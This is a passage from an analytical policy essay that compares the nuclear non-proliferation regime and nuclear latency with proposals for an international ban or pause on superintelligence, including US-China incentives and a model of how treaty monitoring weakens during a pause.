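The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the closest nuclear precedent for binding the strongest state, and it failed. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Both the United States and China could object to a halt in AI development on similar grounds. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their agreement. A Chinese negotiator might reply that the United States would be stopping while ahead and would keep its better models and chips.

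Neither the United States nor China would gain much time by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. For those other developers, Coe and Vaynman's model fits AI quite well, since the two countries would share an interest in not being overtaken by a third.

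It is unclear whether they could act on that interest. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Maddux's forum, asks whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that great-power competition is already eroding the cooperation behind the nuclear regime.

### The economic value of superintelligence

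Nuclear weapons don't make money, so generals and physicists argued for them but shareholders did not. The NPT's drafters could therefore ban the weapons while keeping the profitable part of the technology legal and even offering help with it. A ban on superintelligence would forbid what many investors hope will be the most profitable technology ever built.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) extends this argument by contrasting nuclear power, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, with AI, which has uses in almost every industry. The article describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get without them. Uranium and plutonium met that condition. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers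 of them into China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. On this view, export controls delay access to advanced chips, and a government still has to decide how to use the delay.

This argument is strong against restricting AI in general but weaker against a ban on superintelligence, which could leave existing AI systems in use. A country that accepted such a ban would keep its coding assistants and translation software but lose any further wealth that more capable systems might bring. The AI Frontiers article also concedes that superintelligence, unlike ordinary AI, might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage. Still, companies and investors counting on wealth from more capable systems would oppose a ban inside each country, and the NPT's supporters faced no comparable lobby.

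### Paying with chips and safe AI

Some proposals would compensate states for holding back. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is modelled on "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing the benefits of nuclear technology while controlling its dangers. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and keep chips and cloud computing from states that refused to join. The benefits might include subsidised use of AI models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity or cash.

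By O'Keefe's count at the time, the United States and allied democracies held more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, which gave them a great deal to offer or withhold. Under his plan, members could keep developing more powerful AI as long as it met common safety standards, so the plan is not a ban on superintelligence.

The MIRI draft would use similar rewards to support an actual ban. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and using economic sanctions where these incentives aren't enough. Chip factories would keep running under monitoring. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that states outside the treaty could lose the right to rent chips in member countries or use AI models over the internet.

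This could be a good deal for most states. O'Keefe expects that the first countries to develop AI will tend to take an outsized share of the gains. A state with no chance of coming first gives up very little by promising not to try, and it gains if nobody else tries. It is in much the same position as the West African official's country.

O'Keefe warns that a state could accept chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in return for complying, then leave the agreement and keep them. Renting out access is safer because the supplier can cut it off, but this also makes it less attractive to the recipient.

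The larger problem is that these benefits are worth least to the states whose compliance matters most, the United States and China, which have their own AI infrastructure and don't need a treaty to get it. O'Keefe would start with America's democratic allies. He leaves open whether China could join, but thinks the plan would be seriously weakened if China stayed out and built its own chip industry. American policy has since moved towards a club aimed at China. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is meant to build a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China on AI supply chains, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026).

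### Companies as the parties to be bound

The NPT binds states, which made sense when governments ran the weapons programs. But the organisations racing to build superintelligence are mostly companies. A treaty would bind them only through national law, and a government that signed in good faith might still regulate them badly.

Companies should be easier to bind than states in one respect, because a government can fine a company or imprison its managers, and nobody can do that to a government. O'Keefe thinks his plan would probably work best if private companies did most of the advanced development, because states would find it harder to police their own projects. He also worries that states would be lenient with national champions for security reasons.

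The distinction between company and state may already be weakening. In June 2026 Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* noted reports that senior Trump administration officials had discussed taking equity stakes in major AI companies, and that Sam Altman had raised the idea of OpenAI voluntarily giving the government shares. A government with a stake in a company would profit from that company's superintelligence bid, which it was supposed to prevent.

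Companies might also want an assurance about their rivals, which Wulf says states wanted from the NPT. Scher and colleagues point out that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. Anthropic has called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development of the most advanced AI. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes an AI newsletter, reported that about 1,337 employees of Western AI labs had asked the US government to help them pace AI progress.

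These appeals are easy to make while no such rule exists. Still, a company that stops alone loses customers to its competitors, and a law that stops them all removes much of that penalty. An American law would not stop Chinese competitors, so solving the companies' problem depends on both governments.

### If superintelligence endangers its builder

In one important way, the exchange could be easier for AI than it was for the bomb. A state that builds a nuclear weapon can expect to control it, so it might prefer to be the only state that has one. If nobody can control superintelligence, no state should want to be the only one that has it. Each government would then have a selfish reason to hold back, even if it received nothing in return.

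A simple calculation shows how much depends on what leaders believe. Suppose a leader values building superintelligence successfully at +1, a rival's success at 0, a world without superintelligence at 0 and a catastrophe at −10. Suppose also that only the first builder matters and that the danger is the same whoever builds. The expected values are then as follows.

| Chance of catastrophe | Build first | Everyone holds back | Hold back while a rival builds |
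|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1% | +0.89 | 0 | −0.1 |

A leader who puts the danger at 10 percent would rather have a general halt than win the race. But the same leader would build if a rival was going to build anyway, since building scores −0.1 and holding back scores −1. This leader would stop without payment if convinced that the rival would stop too. A leader who puts the danger at 1 percent would want to build even if everyone else had stopped, and would need a large payment or a credible threat to hold back. With these numbers, leaders prefer a general halt to winning the race if they put the danger above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

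The value of −10 is arbitrary. If a catastrophe counts a thousand times as heavily as success, a general halt is the better choice once the chance of catastrophe reaches about 0.1 percent. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and they think leaders would act if they understood the risk.

I expect real leaders to be harder to persuade than this suggests. A leader may well believe that superintelligence is very dangerous if a reckless rival builds it but much less so if the country's own careful engineers do, which makes winning look like the safe choice. A general halt would also reward anyone who cheats and manages to control the resulting superintelligence.

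### What Washington and Beijing have said

American statements suggest that the government expects to gain from winning an AI race. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, says the United States has publicly committed to winning and has removed the previous administration's AI rules to move faster. China has talked more about cooperation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and a plan that included technology sharing and common governance frameworks. Those proposals resemble the help in Article IV more than the renunciation in Article II.

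When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, so the name of the talks is not evidence of progress toward a ban. Trump's remark at the United Nations about winning superintelligence may also have been about AI in general, which makes it weaker evidence of an American bid for superintelligence.

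The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government still used "AI" in its statement. Otherwise the two texts nearly match, and both describe the purpose of the talks as exchanging views on "risks and benefits". Neither government offers in these passages to hold back its own developers if the other does the same.

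Beijing afterwards called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, as The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported. In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had launched the dialogue, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Both governments evidently accept that AI carries risks worth discussing, but they could accept that without believing that superintelligence would endanger whoever built it. An incident channel is useful to rivals who intend to keep developing the technology. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, five years before the NPT opened for signature, and continued to build weapons.

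Public statements may be incomplete, since the superpowers hid some of their collusion over the NPT. Better evidence would be an offer to give something up, such as an offer to limit the largest American training runs once China adopts the same limit.

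## States that could build a bomb and have not

States that joined the NPT without the bomb promised not to build nuclear weapons, but they could still run the plants that produce the material for them. A state with such plants has nuclear latency, meaning it could build a bomb but hasn't. Japan has been in this position for decades and other governments rarely object, while Iran has faced sanctions and air strikes over its plants.

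### How civilian plants bring a state close to a bomb

Latency comes mainly from enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium atom that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium has about 140 other uranium atoms for each atom of uranium-235, and typical power-reactor fuel has about 24. Bomb-grade uranium has roughly one other atom for every nine atoms of uranium-235. A plant that has made reactor fuel has already removed most of the other atoms and done about three-quarters of the work of making bomb material, and the same centrifuges can do the rest.

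Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel in acid and extract the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into a bomb. Used fuel is so radioactive that it is hard to steal or handle, but separated plutonium is much easier to work with.

Under the Foster criteria, neither activity breaks Article II as long as it is safeguarded and peaceful. Goodman recounts how some delegations tried and failed to amend the NPT to spell out a right to this technology. The treaty therefore allows members to build such plants but doesn't oblige anyone to sell them the equipment.

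Latency means having the equipment and skill to build a bomb, while hedging is a policy. The Israeli scholar Ariel Levite described hedging in 2002 as a strategy of keeping, or seeming to keep, the option of building nuclear weapons fairly quickly with a country's own technology, in anything from several weeks to a few years. The Netherlands has latency because it hosts a large enrichment plant, but hardly anyone suspects it of hedging. Outsiders can count centrifuges, but they have to infer hedging from leaked papers, officials' remarks and plants that make little commercial sense.

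### Japan's plutonium and the Rokkasho plant

At the end of 2025, Japan owned about 44.4 tons of separated plutonium, according to its Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). About 9.9 tons were in Japan, and the rest was in Britain and France, where plants had reprocessed Japanese fuel under contract.

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the material in Japan alone would be enough for about 1,200. The stock is less useful to a bomb-maker than that number implies, because it came from power reactors and weapon designers prefer purer plutonium. Some of it is also inside finished fuel, so engineers would have to extract it again.

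Japan's policy is to hold no plutonium without a specific purpose, and since 2018 it has also aimed to reduce its stock. The total didn't change in 2025, because Japanese plants separated no plutonium and Japanese reactors used none. The total already included the 1.3 tons that arrived from France that year as fuel for the Takahama power station.

The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, could add far more plutonium. Construction began in 1993. By August 2024 its owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel, had announced 27 delays, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024). The plant is now due for completion by the end of March 2027. The local governor expects another delay, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026).

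Under the company's current plan, Rokkasho would separate 3.2 tons of plutonium a year by fiscal 2030, enough for about 400 bombs by the IAEA's measure. A new fuel factory would use only 2 tons that year, according to the panel's *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). The other 1.2 tons would add to the stock unless reactors used that much plutonium from elsewhere.

Japan has little fuel of its own, and its governments have long justified reprocessing spent fuel as a way to get more energy from imported uranium. But fuel made from the recovered plutonium costs more than fresh uranium fuel, and The Japan Times (2017) described Japan as the only state without nuclear weapons that was going ahead with commercial reprocessing. Some people therefore suspect that Japan is keeping open the option of building a bomb.

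The United States has a say in Japan's reprocessing because it supplied much of Japan's nuclear fuel and technology, on condition that Japan ask before reprocessing the used fuel. In 1977, President Jimmy Carter's administration at first tried to stop Japan from starting an earlier plant at Tokai. An agreement that took effect in 1988 replaced case-by-case permission with advance consent for 30 years. It renewed automatically in 2018, and either government can now end it with six months' notice. The United States can also suspend its consent if it sees a sharply higher risk of proliferation. A Japanese government that decided to build a bomb would therefore risk its civilian nuclear industry as well as its alliance with the United States.

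### What Japanese governments have considered

Japanese officials have studied building the bomb several times, usually in secret. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato's government commissioned a group of scholars, who reported in 1968 and 1970 that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs. They advised against it because the bombs would isolate Japan diplomatically and do little to protect a small, crowded country. Japan's Defense Agency reached a similar conclusion in 1995.

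A 1969 planning paper from Japan's Foreign Ministry is better evidence of hedging. It recommended that Japan do without nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical potential to make them. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976.

In 2006 the Sankei newspaper reported on another internal government paper, which estimated that a prototype warhead would take at least three to five years, several hundred engineers and 200 to 300 billion yen. Commentators often suggest it would take Japan only months. The paper assumed that Japan would first build a special reactor to make purer plutonium, so a government willing to use the plutonium it already had might be faster. If the estimate is right, Japan has plenty of latency but is not a threshold state.

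The political scientist Jacques Hymans thinks politics would be a bigger obstacle to a Japanese bomb than engineering. In 2011 he argued that Japanese nuclear policy had gradually acquired many "veto players", people or bodies that can block a change. These include ministries, power companies and prefectural governors, so any sharp turn in policy, including a decision to build a bomb, would be very hard.

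Rokkasho fits his argument well. Successive governments have wanted the plant, but it still isn't running after more than 30 years. One cause of the delay announced in 2024 was the regulator's review of the company's earthquake modelling of the ground beneath the plant. The same institutions seem unlikely to approve a warhead factory without objection. But a government that feared an invasion might suspend the normal rules, and we can't infer from the history of a civilian project how long the veto players would hold out.

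Sato announced in 1967 that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. That policy has come under pressure since late 2025. In December 2025 an unnamed security official told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons, and the government reaffirmed its pledge the next day (Kelly and Geddie, *Japan reaffirms no-nukes pledge after official floats weapons idea*, Reuters). Even the official thought a change would be difficult under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, because the political risks were high and the country had not debated the question (Jiji Press, *Senior Japan Official Backs Possession of Nuclear Weapons*, 2025).

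Since then, the government has mostly debated whether to let in American nuclear weapons. Before taking office, Takaichi had long wanted to revise the principle that forbids this. In October 2026 she told parliament that her government upheld all three non-nuclear principles but that there was "still room for discussion" of how its security documents word them, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). By November the government was considering an exception that would allow nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency. *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) traces the idea to a foreign minister who told parliament in 2010 that a future government might have to accept a port call by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons. A decision is due by the end of the year.

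Japan's government may also drop a reference to the non-nuclear principles from its arms export rules, though even some in the ruling party have doubts, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with an interest in portraying Japan as rearming, but this article relays reports from Japanese newspapers.

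An emergency port call would not break the NPT, which lets members host an ally's weapons as long as the ally keeps control of them. Germany hosts American bombs on this basis. A port call might even weaken the case for a Japanese bomb by making American protection more believable. The stronger reason for concern is that Japan's defence minister now says people should discuss nuclear policy "without taboo", and a debate that starts with American weapons may extend to a Japanese bomb.

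### Germany, Brazil and South Korea

Germany still enriches uranium but has almost no separated plutonium. Japan's Cabinet Office lists Germany's stock as 0.0 tons at the end of 2024. The German enrichment plant, at Gronau, belongs to Urenco, which has British, Dutch and German owners, so a German government would find it awkward to use the plant for weapons work.

Brazil's armed forces ran a secret enrichment program until about 1990. Civilian governments then opened it up, agreed to mutual inspections with Brazil's old rival Argentina, and joined the NPT in 1998. Brazil still enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Most NPT members have accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access, but Brazil has refused it.

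South Korea has a large nuclear power industry but no enrichment or reprocessing plant. In the 1970s it tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France while running a secret bomb program, and dropped the purchase under American pressure. *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, a technical thesis, finds that either technology would shorten South Korea's path to a bomb, and that commercial enrichment would shorten it most. Even so, the United States said in November 2025 that it would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing there.

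### Counting latent states

The number of latent states depends heavily on the definition. One loose standard counts any country with a civilian nuclear program, which could mean as many as 69. A strict one requires large-scale production of nuclear fuel, and five states without nuclear weapons meet it: Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands.

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, searched for every enrichment or reprocessing plant built between 1939 and 2012 in the 69 countries that had ever operated a research reactor. They counted a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it, and they found 241 plants in 31 countries. Of these countries, 21 have never acquired nuclear weapons. The other ten are the nine that have them today and South Africa.

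Twenty-one countries had the means to build a bomb and never did. That is encouraging for the norm, but some of the 21 are weak examples of restraint. The dataset counts even a small laboratory as latency, so it includes Yugoslavia, which could separate only tiny amounts of plutonium. The 21 also include Iraq, which still wanted a bomb but failed to get one because other states used force.

Twenty-two of the 31 countries built at least one plant with some military purpose. At most ten of those 22 ended up with weapons, so at least a dozen stopped short of getting them.

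### Whether latency protects a state

A state might stop short because being able to build a bomb already gives it some of the benefits of having one. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of his 2024 book on the subject, Fuhrmann describes three ways this could deter an attack. An attacked state could respond by building nuclear weapons, which its attacker presumably doesn't want. It could build them and later use them against the attacker. Or a potential attacker might hold back because it isn't sure the state is still unarmed.

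In 1977 the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč publicly warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone invaded, and added that whether it had to do so depended "least of all on Yugoslavia".

Fuhrmann and Tkach tested whether latent states are attacked less. For each pair of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000, they looked at whether one started a militarized dispute with the other, which could be anything from a threat of force to war. With other factors held at their averages, latent targets were nearly 40 percent less likely to face a dispute than other targets. The result held after they accounted for active bomb programs, but they call it preliminary. The risk is also small to begin with, since most pairs of countries have no dispute in most years.

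In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark used a different research design, covered a wider range of military and bargaining outcomes, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They find that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". A state with new enrichment plants may attract sanctions or air strikes, and it has no weapon to retaliate with.

Neither study can rule out that latent states differ from others in ways that matter more than their plants. Many are rich countries with powerful allies, and an attacker might leave Japan alone because of the US Navy. Latency may not be a safe substitute for a bomb, and Fuhrmann himself now describes it as a path to security "rife with obstacles".

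The evidence that states use latency to bargain with allies is stronger. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) examines South Korea, Japan and North Korea. Japanese officials threatened to keep their civilian nuclear program free of restrictions while pressing Washington to return Okinawa. South Korea sought plutonium technology in the early 1970s to stop American troops from leaving.

In Volpe's explanation, such a state has to convince others both that it will build a bomb if it doesn't get what it wants and that it won't if it does. If it has too little technology, its threat is empty, and if it is too close to a bomb, nobody trusts its promise to stop. He finds a "sweet spot" in between, around the point where a state becomes able to produce fissile material. This finding is uncomfortable for the norm because it means a state can gain by approaching the line that the norm forbids it to cross.

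### Why other states accept Japan's program and not Iran's

Iranian officials have sometimes cited Japan as a precedent because it has both enrichment and reprocessing plants and remains an NPT member in good standing. The two countries differ in several ways, and comparing them with other countries helps show which differences matter.

| State | Enrichment or reprocessing | Nuclear-armed protector | Secret or undeclared nuclear work | Response of other states |
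|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Both | Yes | None found | Accepted |
| Germany | Enrichment | Yes | None found | Accepted |
| Brazil | Enrichment | No | Yes, until about 1990 | Accepted once Brazil opened up |
| South Korea | Neither | Yes | Yes, in the 1970s and in later experiments | Mixed |
| Iran | Enrichment | No | Yes, for about 18 years before 2003 | Sanctions and air strikes |

US protection evidently helps, because it gives a state less reason to want its own bomb and gives Washington a way to punish it for trying. But South Korea, like Japan, had US protection in the 1970s, and the United States still blocked its reprocessing plant because of its bomb program. Brazil, meanwhile, enriches uranium without a nuclear-armed protector.

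Openness to inspectors is a better explanation. In June 2026 the IAEA said it had found no sign of diversion or undeclared work in Japan, and concluded that all of the country's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 2025. Japan has also published its plutonium holdings every year since 1994. Matsukubo, a critic in Japan, complains in *Japan’s Separated Plutonium Inventory (as of Dec. 31, 2024)* that the official figures have given less detail about individual facilities since the release for 2022.

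Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark's statistical study *Atomic Ambiguity* (2022) finds that states with openly acknowledged laboratory-scale plants tend to receive more cooperation from the United States. Openness may encourage that cooperation, but the causation could also run the other way, since friends of the United States have less reason to hide their laboratories.

The biggest difference is probably Iran's past concealment. As Goodman explains, other states presume that nuclear work under safeguards is peaceful, but a state loses that presumption if it diverts material or works in secret. After the discoveries of 2003, Iran had to convince other governments that its declared plants were not cover for something else. Brazil had also hidden its work, but it disclosed it voluntarily before joining the NPT and let its main rival, Argentina, inspect its plants.

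Favouritism also affects how the norm is enforced. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 percent, without telling the IAEA. The agency's board expressed concern but never formally found that South Korea had broken its safeguards agreement. In 2005 the board did formally find that Iran had broken its agreement.

The IAEA board had reasons to treat South Korea and Iran differently. South Korea had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium and cooperated with the inspectors, while Iran had hidden a large program for years. Still, both states had failed to declare enrichment, and it's hard to believe that an adversary of the United States would have received only an expression of concern, as South Korea did.

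Concealment is therefore the main reason for the different treatment, though friendship with the United States affects how much benefit of the doubt a state gets. It's impossible to separate the two cleanly because no US adversary without nuclear weapons has had both large enrichment plants and a clean record, so nobody knows how Washington would treat one. The nearest evidence is the 2015 nuclear agreement, which let Iran enrich limited amounts of uranium under extra inspection.

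### Whether tolerance strengthens the norm

The best argument for tolerating latency is that fewer countries would have joined the NPT if it had forbidden latency. West Germany and Japan both worried in the 1960s that the treaty would hold back their nuclear industries, and a ban on enrichment and reprocessing might have kept them out. Giving up these technologies was still an unpopular idea in 2004, when President George W. Bush proposed guaranteed fuel supplies for countries that renounced both. Goodman recalls that some governments suspected a plan to take away their rights.

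Allowing states to enrich uranium also makes enrichment easier to monitor, because a state that can do it legally has less reason to hide it, and inspectors can watch a declared plant.

Pauly (2021) argues in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that because nuclear technology has peaceful uses, a government caught working towards a bomb can back down while insisting that it never wanted one. If every enrichment plant counted as a weapons program, such governments would have to confess or defy the inspectors, and some would defy them.

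The argument against tolerance starts from Ford's worry about what a state could build legally. Carl Robichaud, a grantmaker on nuclear risk, writes in the magazine Asterisk that a careful cheater with enough patience is likely to succeed. A state could build up its plants under safeguards for decades and leave only the final steps for a crisis, when other governments would be distracted.

Tolerating one state's ability to build a bomb also gives other states an argument for the same treatment. South Koreans have long asked why they can't have what Japan has. In 2015 Saudi Arabia promised to match whatever enrichment capability Iran had. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) expect that latency may spread, partly because the nonproliferation regime permits the technology.

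The record so far favours tolerance. Only North Korea has joined the NPT and later developed a bomb, although dozens of members have had advanced nuclear industries. If violations by some members make others more likely to cheat, as Kaplow found, a rule against enrichment that many members broke might have done more damage than a weaker rule that nearly all kept. The record makes the treaty look somewhat more effective than it is, because India, Israel and Pakistan, which wanted to keep their options open, never joined.

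Other governments have also tolerated latent states because making a weapon would still take time, which those governments could use to offer protection or threaten punishment. An AI program allowed to come close to superintelligence might not give them that time. The United States has offered protection to Japan and South Korea. If either lost confidence in that protection, other governments would worry much more about the plants and plutonium they now tolerate, even though the state had broken no rule.

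## How close to superintelligence a permitted AI program could come

An AI threshold state would be a country that had not yet broken any rule but whose developers could build superintelligence within months of a decision to do so. It would keep its chips, researchers and current models, and avoid one forbidden step, such as a training run above an agreed size.

Almost any ban would leave some countries with much of what a superintelligence bid requires. Even the MIRI draft would let people keep running existing models, so the United States and China would start in this position. How safe this is depends on how long the forbidden step would take, and whether it would still take that long five years into the agreement.

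### How much AI research AI already does

The share of AI research that a developer has automated is the best available sign of how close it is to superintelligence, because a company whose models could do all of its research might improve them far faster than its staff can. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. It published the estimate in September alongside *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

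Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervised, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, though Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude gave the ratings.

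A company's model is not an impartial grader of its own importance. But if the grading was equally lenient at the start and the end, leniency would not explain a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had staff working at Anthropic from August to October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times, and they guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. The estimate dropped to 1.4 times when other developers' models were included.

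In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders can't check METR's judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

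None of this gives a breakout time. An inspector who knows how many centrifuges a plant has can estimate how many weeks it needs to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, but nobody knows how much research separates today's models from superintelligence. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) cites forecasts of how long part of that progress would take, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months, but the forecasters' slow cases run from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

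### Plan A's five-year pause

The best-known proposal for stopping close to superintelligence and staying there is Plan A, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers doubt that people can prevent superintelligence altogether and want the world to be ready when it comes.

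The two governments make their deal in 2029, pause development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited facilities.

For those five years, both countries would be threshold states, each with AI as good as the best human researchers and a growing stock of chips to run it on. Gan asks how long they could trust each other in that position.

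### How long a rival needs to catch up

Gan models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning the spread of knowledge from the leader. In any month:

*follower's progress = own research + 10.6% × (leader's level − follower's level)*

If the leader halts, the follower gains quickly at first because it has a lot left to learn from the leader. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start of the example, but it fades as the gap narrows, and the follower has to cover the last stretch through its own research, which is much slower. The follower needs 12 months to draw level, twice its original lag. Gan calls this period the catch-up time.

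A simplified version, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, explains the factor of two. If *u* is the follower's rate of progress from diffusion divided by its rate of progress from its own research when the leader halts, the catch-up time is (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u* times the original lag. When *u* is 3.9, the multiplier is 2, and a six-month lag becomes 12 months.

Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to the amount of diffusion it implies. The new result is what happens to that figure once both countries pause.

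### Why the time shrinks while both countries comply

During a mutual pause, neither country trains better models, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. After 24 months, the follower has 16 times as much compute as at the start and can do its own research four times as fast.

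The follower is still exactly as far behind as when the pause began. But if it started a secret program at month 24, it would catch up with the frozen leader in 5.74 months. The catch-up time falls by about half instead of three-quarters because extra chips speed up only the follower's own research, not diffusion.

The leader has to discover the secret program and restart its own before the follower catches up. The response window is the time the leader has to make that discovery, which equals the catch-up time minus the time needed to restart. Gan's main example assumes that the leader can restart at once, so the window, like the catch-up time, shrinks from 12 months to 5.74.

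### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

A shorter window makes cheating harder to deter. Gan gives each government a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other races. A government that cheats gets 3.2 if the other side doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if it does, because both then race.

With these numbers, a government does no better by cheating if it has at least a 32 percent chance of getting caught within the window, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. A 32 percent chance over 12 months requires only fairly relaxed monitoring, with inspectors taking 31 months on average to find a secret program. Reaching 32 percent in 5.74 months requires about twice the intensity, which Gan assumes costs twice as much.

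Each government gains 1.5 by keeping the agreement instead of racing, so it will pay up to 1.5 for monitoring. The cost passes that limit between months 18 and 24:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from the agreement | Worth keeping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Yes |
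| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

The two governments can sustain the agreement as long as the window is at least 6.89 months, which it is through month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, they can sustain it through month 31.8. The calculation stops applying then because the example's 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so the agreement doesn't necessarily collapse at that point. If monitoring costs twice as much, the governments never sign.

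The last sustainable date also falls if the leader needs time to restart, from month 18.9 to 14.8 for a one-month delay and to 10.9 for a two-month delay. A commitment by both sides to do equal amounts of safety research would extend the date to month 25.5, because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable.

"Sustain" here means only that a government should expect no net benefit from cheating. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even if both governments spent their entire gain on monitoring at the start of the pause, a cheater would succeed about half the time. Those odds are alarming if a single success could be decisive, though they might be tolerable for many kinds of arms control.

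### When the rivals are equally capable

Gan's main example may favor the leader. Its follower relies so heavily on diffusion that its own research matches what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its compute. China might be less dependent on diffusion, since in Plan A's figures it has about a tenth as much compute as the United States even before the deal.

A follower that has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research, but is still six months behind, would need 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The governments could not sustain an agreement even on the first day at the original price of monitoring, but they could at least begin one at half that price.

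If the two countries are also equal in capability, a secret program puts the cheater ahead at once, and no monitoring could be quick enough to prevent that. An agreement can then work only if a small lead isn't decisive. Gan finds that if six months of full-speed progress is enough to win, the agreement is never sustainable. If winning takes 12 months, the agreement holds until month 12.4. If the cheater must get from automated engineering to AI that surpasses every human scientist, which takes 18 months in the model, it holds until month 22.8.

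An agreement that treats both countries equally may be easier for Beijing to accept, but making them equal also gives each less warning if the other cheats.

### How far to trust the dates

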